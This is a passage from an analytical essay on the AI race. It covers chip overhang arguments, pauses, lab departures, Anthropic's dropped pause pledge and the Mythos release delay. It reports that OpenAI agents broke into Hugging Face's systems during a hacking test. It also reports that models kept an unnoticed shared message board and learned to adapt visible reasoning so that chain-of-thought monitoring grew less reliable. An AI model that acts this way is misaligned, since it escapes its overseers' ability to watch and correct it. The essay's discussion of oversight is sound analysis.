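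Altman's plans for chip production soon led critics to question how seriously he took the argument. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely did not expect him to raise that much, but calculated that even 1 percent of it would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment and enlarge the overhang that Altman had claimed to fear. Mowshowitz, whom Lovely quotes, concluded that "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move".

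Some readers defended Altman's plan in LessWrong's discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. One argued that the danger comes from chips that sit idle, or do other work, until somebody discovers what they could do. New chips that go straight into AI clusters give developers immediate feedback, so progress stays continuous. Another participant answered with two thought experiments. If the next century's progress happened overnight, takeoff would last a day, so hurrying doesn't always make takeoff slower. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, takeoff would be as fast as if they had stayed awake, so delay doesn't always make it faster.

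On this account, the ingredient that is scarce when AGI arrives limits how quickly stronger systems can follow. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should keep that ingredient scarce while everything else advances. If it is chips, as Altman's 2023 essay implies, then making more of them works against that goal. The point about idle chips doesn't justify the plan either, because a company that runs chatbots on a million chips can switch them to a new system, which could then run as a great many copies of itself.

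In a later comment, Lovely wrote that the post had aged well, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Those deals also show how much unspent money there had been in 2023. This is good evidence that fear of an overhang was not what made OpenAI hurry, though it doesn't refute the overhang argument itself, which doesn't depend on Altman's fundraising. Some readers suggested a simpler motive, that Altman leans towards the person-affecting view. That would be a reason to hurry, but not because hurrying makes the transition gentler.

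### What safety researchers learn from stronger models

In 2023 OpenAI said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Belrose made the same point using the history of alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they developed theories, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She considered most of that work useless and some of it misleading, and expected a pause to bring back the habit of believing plausible ideas that nobody could test.

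She was right that researchers had badly needed something to study, but a pause in 2023 would not have left them as short of material as in 2019, because they would still have had GPT-4. The researchers Alexander spoke to said they already had enough work with existing systems and would most like to understand those before the next generation came out. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

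A better example for Belrose's side came in 2024, after she wrote, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its developers could read this written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and look for signs of bad intentions. They rewarded the model for its results and tried never to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gave the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. They also hid the reasoning from customers, mainly so that nobody would later press them to tidy it up. Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The monitoring depended on an advance in capability, since earlier models did not reason at length in writing.

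Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Current models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line they were trying to keep between the two. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They have also become much more capable without writing anything down, so more of their thinking can't be read. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, but the method OpenAI would use to check this is becoming less reliable. He hopes to repair it, partly by training monitors that can examine the network's internals.

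As models grew stronger, safety researchers therefore gained an important tool and then began to lose it. If that pattern is general, researchers can learn little from a model that is too weak and cannot read one that is too strong, so models in between are the most useful to them. The argument that safety work needs capable models would then favour moving quickly to that middle level and staying there. Nobody knew in 2023 where that level would be, but Pachocki's account suggests that models which reasoned openly, and could do little without writing their reasoning out, were close to it.

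Altman set his own test in 2023, writing that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. Three and a half years later, Pachocki warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". This admission is significant because he has every reason to present OpenAI's work favourably. But he also thinks that without help from more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training into new situations, which is a version of the 2023 argument.

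### Living with weaker systems

According to OpenAI, a gradual transition would let people see AI's benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. Alexander pointed out that a company that believed this would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. But within four months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot and had released GPT-4. The company's approach was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do years of research in secret and release the results all at once.

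Legislators did learn from the early systems. The European Commission gave little thought to general-purpose models when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added rules for them, the first of which took effect in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, its successors could write software and reason through difficult mathematics. OpenAI also tried to influence the law. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, a classification that would have brought stricter requirements.

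In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz collects views on how adaptation was going by August 2026. The economist Samuel Hammond thought that human researchers had once worked slowly enough to leave people time between models to test each one and strengthen their defences. He judged that capability had "already started outstripping our adaptive capacity". METR could no longer measure how long the best models could work on their own, and companies had little time to secure their computers before criminals could get models that were good at breaking into them. He expected AI-run research to eliminate almost all the time between models, with leaps that had taken three to six months arriving every day. That forecast extrapolates a long way from a short trend, but his observations about testing and security don't depend on it.

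Experience with weaker systems may also frighten people into action while there is still time. Alexander called this the fire alarm argument, and imagined a stronger AI doing something scary, such as murdering a few people with a drone, years before superintelligence. Something milder happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Mowshowitz, many people became far more alarmed. Senator Bernie Sanders told the leading companies to stop development, and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading laboratory to work on making models more capable. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but he was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

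People heard the warning, but it came late, because OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training before the company noticed. People learn from living alongside a weaker system only if they are watching what it does.

The case for gradual adaptation mainly supports releasing models early, which a developer can do while training new ones more slowly. If Google had released the chatbots it kept internal in 2021, people could have started adapting a year earlier without anyone training a stronger model.

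Pachocki now offers a different reason for speed, which he considers the strongest. He argues that people need powerful, aligned AI to secure critical computer systems, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential development to a case where AI is both the threat and the defence, and it works only if defenders get new models well before attackers do. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

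### The letter of March 2023 and the case for a longer pause

A month after Altman's essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer stopped. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the pause might not have delayed his company much.

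A six-month pause would not have produced much of an overhang either. If methods improve threefold a year, a six-month delay allows a two- to fourfold jump, depending on whether companies keep buying chips. By comparison, outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about seventy times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. The stronger objection to so short a pause is that researchers were unlikely to learn much from six extra months with GPT-4.

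Belrose argued against longer pauses imposed by governments. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and that the authority needed to enforce one could lead to permanent global tyranny. She predicted that a pause in only some countries would drive the least cautious researchers abroad or underground, encourage other governments to leap ahead, and set a deadline by which it had to end. Nobody has tried such a pause, so these predictions remain untested, though the small gap between American and Chinese developers gives some support to the one about a deadline.

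Two of her other claims have aged less well. She assumed that realistic pauses would leave out hardware, but the most detailed proposal for a halt now centres on chips, though no government has adopted it. She also thought it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned than it already was. She argued that because developers can see and adjust every number in a neural network, training would almost surely find a secret plan to kill people and make it less likely. OpenAI's agents were also neural networks that their developers could adjust, yet they attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki explains that when developers train a model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to adapt its apparently well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal. Being able to adjust a system is an advantage, but developers also have to know what to reward.

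Three months before the letter, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. She observed that they would take on the enormous task of making a superintelligence safe, but at the first difficulty gave up on persuading people not to build one. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection kills half a million people a year. Even a short delay seemed worthwhile to her, because in each extra year a few of the world's eight billion people might do something useful about the problem.

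Grace also questioned whether a careful developer must race against a careless one. In one of her models, the careless rival does no safety work, but half of any safety work the careful developer does also protects the rival's system. The careful developer does best to put everything into safety, even though it gives up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than winning with an unsafe system. The result depends on numbers she invented, and above all on the rival using the research. Still, it shows that "they will build it anyway" can be a reason to do safety work that others can copy. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) adds that the AI itself may win this race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which one side can win.

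Grace was less sure whether haste makes progress smoother. She considered the possibility that pushing ahead now would use up room for growth and force slower progress later, which is close to Altman's argument. She also considered whether a developer should save its chance to slow down for when models are more informative. She found both ideas plausible but thought either could be wrong, and she knew of no decisive analysis.

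She was more confident that people could be persuaded, and guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would slow things down considerably. Several of them have since come to agree, at least in public. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In the same essay he said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier.

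## How individuals have decided to join, stay or leave (from 2023)

Pachocki wrote his warning while working for one of the companies he hoped would slow down. Thousands of other people in a similar position have to decide whether to help build a technology they think might kill everyone. Philosophers considered much the same choice half a century ago, using weapons research as their example.

### What "someone else will do it" excuses

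In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the work will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

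Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply believes. George is responsible for his own acts in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's, and if he must set his convictions aside whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, they hardly guide his life. One can reply that George is keeping his conscience clean by letting the zealous chemist build weapons that will kill people. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, soldiers will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them himself, and Williams accepted that Jim should probably shoot. If taking a job would really make superintelligence safer, a person would need a very strong objection to justify refusing it.

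Few AI engineers are in George's position, though. He slows the research because he would do the job less well than the other candidate, whereas a company usually hires the applicant it expects to do the job best. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, makes this point against the excuse. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit increases the total amount of work. An engineer hired to make models more capable would have to work badly on purpose to do good in George's way.

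Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred villagers about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

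One of the anonymous advisers whom 80,000 Hours quotes argued that a single researcher makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only a six-thousandth. But a six-thousandth of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose that 6,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by two years, and that each lost year adds four percentage points to the risk of extinction. One researcher's share is about three hours, or roughly 107,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. If the runner-up for her job would have done nine-tenths as much, her taking it still adds nearly 11,000 expected deaths.

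She would also bring the benefits forward by three hours. If superintelligence ended death, that would save about 20,000 lives, or 2,000 after the same discount. Being replaceable reduces the harms and benefits by the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful job into a beneficial one. Being replaceable doesn't reduce her salary or the experience she gains, which may be why the excuse appeals to people who already want the job. The anonymous adviser thought such experience would make people much more useful to AI safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of that argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but does not reject it entirely.

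An engineer is replaceable only because other qualified people would accept the post. If they would also accept it because someone else would, each is using the others' willingness as an excuse, although together they could leave the post empty. Whoever takes the job is also a participant, even if the outcome would have been the same without her. Rotblat left Los Alamos knowing that the project would go on, and it would be odd to call his departure pointless for that reason.

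### Second thoughts at OpenAI and Google

Paul Christiano is one of the few researchers to have published an assessment of whether their own safety work did harm. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he reviewed his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train ChatGPT. He still endorsed the work and thought it had sped up AI only modestly, but he warned against treating all progress with the method as progress in alignment.

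A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the harm was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had the same effect as adding about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and he gave Christiano's method most of the credit. But another participant argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have used this method or found something equally good without the earlier work.

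Both sides were guessing about something they couldn't measure. If informed people can't agree whether a piece of research did net harm, even years after it was finished, someone choosing a job should not be very confident about whether their work will do net harm. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit research centre, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the United States government's new AI Safety Institute.

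Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75. He told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he no longer did. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He was ready to retire, so he gave up little by leaving. He hoped to improve public understanding rather than change what Google did.

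Hinton also changed his mind about a halt. In May 2023 he said he had not signed that spring's open letter because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He worked on governance there and had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as AGI approached, but he no longer expected it to. He feared that he and his colleagues were rushing forward and "rationalizing our actions". OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After a public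 outcry that May, OpenAI abandoned the practice and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and co-authored *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

Jan Leike left OpenAI a month after Kokotajlo. He had co-led a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, to which OpenAI had publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same research. OpenAI dissolved his old team. Leike still believed that alignment researchers should work at a leading developer, but he had changed his mind about which one.

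Leike could reasonably expect to achieve more where managers gave his work the resources it needed. But with his departure, OpenAI lost another of the people most likely to object to its decisions, as it had when Anthropic's founders left. Kokotajlo's departure had the same drawback, though he did not strengthen a rival developer.

### Joining and leaving Anthropic

The most detailed public account of a decision to join comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he took a job helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this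 directly. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it otherwise.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought the job might be his best chance to help, and because he wanted to see up close an industry he had written about from a distance. He conceded that his task might matter little, since the greatest danger probably comes from an AI that disobeys its instructions, however well they are written. He thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, but was less sure than he wanted to be. He also admitted that this comparison can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else.

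He didn't think his decision depended on that judgment, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. But he wrote that, as a first approximation, someone who joins a company adds to whatever it is already doing, so a job at a harmful company is harmful unless there is a specific reason why it isn't. He also considered whether Anthropic should follow the rule it would want everyone in the race to follow, which might mean shutting down even if no one else did. He rejected this because some developers seem determined to continue whatever others do, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead to theirs. This argument would be weaker as a reason for an individual to take a job, because other potential recruits may share his doubts and be influenced by his example.

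Carlsmith gave up some independence by joining Anthropic, which must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wanted. He has since used that freedom in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which discusses ways of holding the whole industry back.

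Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge mathematician, decided instead to leave. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". No single discovery prompted his decision. He told *TIME*, in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that AI was speeding up and was not under control. Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

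In his resignation post, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were trapped in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company shouldn't take such a gamble unless it was extraordinarily sure that no better path existed. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared what it would do later under pressure.

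He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a large sum. He still holds shares in OpenAI, the company he criticised more harshly. At a minimum, he wants the leading developers to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, and he thought a temporary halt to capability work might be necessary. He appealed to other researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to carry on with their work regardless. He hopes to do work like Kokotajlo's.

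Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and many people in Washington shared it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributes the greater attention to Coxon's more to reach and political timing than to the argument. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, senior researchers then employed at Anthropic, publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon said, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon's resignation clearly drew attention to the danger, but there is no good evidence yet that it slowed anyone down.

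### Similar fears and opposite choices

People who left do not consistently rate the danger higher than people who stayed do. The table gives the risks that people in both groups stated at different times between 2023 and 2026.

| Person | Choice | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI to work independently | 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Christiano | Left OpenAI for a nonprofit, then government | 22% chance that AI takes over |
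| Hinton | Left Google to speak freely | 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within thirty years |
| Carlsmith | Joined Anthropic | "Double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's whole future |
| Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | More than 10% chance within a decade that AI kills everyone |
| Leike | Moved from OpenAI to Anthropic | No figure on leaving; called the work inherently dangerous |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic | "A decent chance the whole thing goes wrong" |

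The figures describe different events, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are close, and the two made opposite choices. They differed more over what they could achieve from inside a company. Carlsmith and Coxon also agreed that competition might make Anthropic reckless, and both wanted developers to hold back together. Carlsmith took a job meant to make Claude safer, while Coxon left one that made models more capable, so each could think the other had chosen sensibly.

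These people are a selected sample, because they chose to publish and journalists or forum readers chose to pay attention. People who turn down an AI job, resign quietly, or stay without thinking much about it usually leave no public record. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements also kept some former staff from criticising the company. The published accounts show what reasons thoughtful people give, but not how common those reasons are among the thousands who work for these companies. Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is one insider's impression.

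Some staff apparently want governments to stop them. In April 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein reported that many unnamed people in the industry had told him they were desperate for regulation, especially if it slowed them down. Others have since made similar demands under their own names, including several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the same statement as Hinton in 2025, and more than 1,300 people at leading developers who signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Coxon described a mood of "almost resignation" among his colleagues, who had accepted the race and were trying to do their own part safely.

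Someone can consistently want a law that stops everyone while refusing to stop alone, since the law would also bind competitors. But an anonymous employee risks nothing by telling a journalist that he would welcome one. Staff would give better evidence of sincerity by pressing their employer to support a particular law that would hurt its business. One reader of Carlsmith's post complained that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views on restraint, but that these views don't appear to guide the company's lobbying. Carlsmith thought he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic does, though he didn't know the details of its policy work.

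### Safety, policy and capability jobs

In its guide to working at leading AI companies, last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs there are among the best in the world for reducing AI risk. But it thinks most mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner, and it recommends avoiding those unless the applicant trusts the company enough to be enthusiastic about its success.

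80,000 Hours favours jobs such as alignment research, work on the rules for releasing models, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) from theft. People in these jobs have stronger models to study and more computing power than most outsiders. 80,000 Hours guesses that good security is worth having even at an irresponsible company. Alignment research can also speed up AI, as the dispute over Christiano's method shows, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces the risk overall.

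Policy staff can help write sensible regulations, but they also help their company shape the rules that govern it and its competitors, a conflict of interest the guide acknowledges. Someone who wants to work on policy may be as effective in government. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. It also urges people inside the companies to use their influence soon, in case they lose it.

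The jobs 80,000 Hours warns against include business, marketing and fund-raising as well as research on stronger models. It thinks training larger models on more data, which was Coxon's field, has probably hastened powerful AI more than any other technical work. It considers work on models after pretraining less likely to have this effect. That distinction became harder to defend a month after the revision, when OpenAI released o1-preview, whose ability to reason came largely from further training after pretraining. Developers have relied heavily on such training ever since. An applicant who followed the guide literally might take a job improving a model's reasoning in the belief that it was relatively harmless.

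The main dissent is that people who fear superintelligence shouldn't work at these companies at all. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no developer has a workable way of aligning an AI smarter than people, and that an extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. If a researcher made an important discovery, her contract might stop her from taking it outside the company. The post concludes that all the work is irresponsible because nobody knows how close the danger is.

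Hubinger and Carlsmith agree with the first of these claims. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. They disagree about whether concerned people should therefore join to help or stay out. The claim that one more safety researcher can do little good is weaker than it looks, because by the same reasoning one more capability engineer can presumably do little harm. The critic needs a further reason to think that the harm adds up faster than the good. The post argues that an aligned superintelligence takes far more work to build than one that merely functions, and that the leading developers spend most of their resources on the latter.

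A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a forum discussion of the group's video channel, argues that 80,000 Hours gave ethically motivated people a "green light" to join AI companies. This, the commenter says, helped to drain universities of people who could have criticised the industry independently or advised governments. Carlsmith accepts a version of this criticism about Anthropic, which he fears may already employ too much of the available safety talent. He decided to join anyway because he thought he could do his particular job better there. If enough other people reason the same way about their own jobs, few independent experts will remain.

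### Money, status and like-minded colleagues

People judging whether their own job is ethical have incentives to conclude that it is. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic might go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would then have shares worth about $20 million. If Anthropic dropped out of the race for safety reasons, much of that money could disappear.

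Carlsmith openly discussed whether to accept shares and decided to do so for the time being. He wanted to give some of the money away, but he also mentioned having freedom later in his career, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He promised to keep thinking about the decision, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost their value. A reader of his post thought that someone who helps assess whether a system is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that it isn't.

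Employees who give their shares away still have a conflict of interest, even though greed no longer affects the decision. An Anthropic employee who had legally pledged half of his shares explained in the same discussion that the company matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares. A donor who believes in the charities therefore has a moral reason, as well as a selfish one, to want the share price to rise. When he argues against a costly delay, he may tell himself that he is protecting the world's poor.

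Another Anthropic employee wrote that he did not notice his shares influencing him when he argued internally for precautions that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt him, but thought other pressures were far stronger, such as his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being on the inside. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in early 2026, wrote in a letter quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* that he and his colleagues constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most".

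The influence of like-minded colleagues may be harder to guard against than that of money, because an employee can sell shares but can't easily replace his friends. 80,000 Hours points out that a company's staff are unusually likely to believe in its decisions, since people who don't are less likely to join or stay. Coxon thought this sometimes produced "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify hurrying. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and spending time with people who worry about the risks. But those people can become insular too, and someone who resigns with a dire warning may win attention and admiration for it.

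The advisers have ties of their own. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the current name of Carlsmith's former employer. The guide recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do about the risks. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. None of this shows that the advice is wrong, and the advisers do warn readers about the companies. But anyone who wants a second opinion should probably ask someone outside this circle.

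An employee can protect herself a little by deciding what would make her leave before she has shares to lose. Carlsmith came close to doing this. He said he would admit his mistake and go if he concluded that he should not be at Anthropic, and he thought the company might someday reach a point where it should drop out of the race. But he did not name a test result or a broken promise that would make him leave. He expected that if he did leave, it would most likely be to do better work somewhere else.

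## Whether a leading developer can afford to slow down (2024 to 2026)

Carlsmith thought Anthropic might someday have to drop out of the race. Developers who fear superintelligence usually promise something less drastic. They say they will get ahead first, then use up their lead on safety when the danger becomes acute. A company that keeps this promise can hurry for years and still be careful at that point.

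### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the economics of existential risk before joining OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, which he left in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the United States' ability to slow down for safety would depend on its lead over China. He thought AI might match human researchers by 2027 and then compress a decade of progress into about a year. People would have to solve much of alignment during that year, while the systems changed faster than anyone could study them. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra alignment work, but with only a month or two it would have little choice but to keep going.

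He therefore wanted the government to protect the companies' secrets from Chinese spies and eventually to take charge of the work. He expected China to accept a deal once an American victory looked certain.

For a slowdown to work, the leading developer needs a lead long enough to finish the remaining safety work, and it has to know roughly how long that lead is. It also has to give up the lead before the dangerous system is running, even though the lead is what it has worked hardest to get.

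Knowing the length matters more than one might expect. Suppose the leader would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by launching today, each month of safety work removes one percentage point, and its rival would run a 30 percent risk. A leader that knows it is six months ahead can wait six months and launch at 14 percent. Now suppose it knows only that its lead is somewhere between nothing and a year, with every length equally likely. The average is still six months. If it waits *d* months, the rival gets there first with probability *d*/12, and the total risk in percent is

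(1 − *d*/12) × (20 − *d*) + (*d*/12) × 30 = 20 − *d*/6 + *d*²/12.

The average risk is lowest at *d* = 1, where it is 19.9 percent. Waiting six months would raise it to 22 percent. Uncertainty about the length of the lead removes almost all of the lead's value for safety. If the leader could watch its rival, it could wait until just before the rival caught up, and its risk would again average 14 percent. Anyone who takes seriously the plan of using a lead to slow down should therefore care about monitoring competitors at least as much as about staying ahead of them.

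Anthropic makes a similar argument to Aschenbrenner's in its account of two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. A lead in chips is easier to measure than a lead in models, but it belongs to a group of countries, so no single company can decide how to use it.

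### Anthropic's first delay and its dropped pledge

Anthropic had held back a model before Aschenbrenner wrote. It finished its first Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed the release by six months, partly to avoid a race, and kept studying the model in the meantime. Amodei has since said that the delay probably gave away the lead in consumer chatbots. Anthropic did not announce the decision at the time, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account of the reasons.

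In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, later listed this change among nine complaints about the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

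The revised policy formally adopts the argument that a leading developer can use its lead to slow down. It describes the incentives frankly, and a company that stops alone while careless rivals continue may make nobody safer. But the policy lets Anthropic judge whether its own lead is large enough to pause. The old promise would have applied however close the competition was, whereas the new policy treats a close race as a reason to continue, even though that is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

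### Four months with Mythos

In the month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic had a lead that gave it room to slow down. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company first had Mythos-class models that February. These models were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April but gave it only to about fifty partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* The partners were to repair important software before attackers could get a similar model. The public got access in June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

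Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company kept selling weaker models, and the arrangement did not limit its research into stronger ones.

This delay was easier for outsiders to check than most, because the partners had the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, believed Anthropic's claim about the danger, reasoning that a false claim would quickly have backfired with the world's biggest technology and security companies involved. Anthropic's motive was harder to check. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped the decision. A company gives up less by withholding a model if it can't serve it to everyone anyway. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software,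 and its website had been down for more than 1 percent of the previous ninety days.

In early October, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights, so no company can now keep that ability private. Anthropic had led China in this skill for about eight months, and had withheld Mythos from the public for half of that time. Amodei says many companies used those months to secure their systems. If so, this is a good example of a developer using its lead to improve safety. However, the delay helped protect against misuse of a finished model and gave alignment researchers no extra time before the next one.

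### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved Astra

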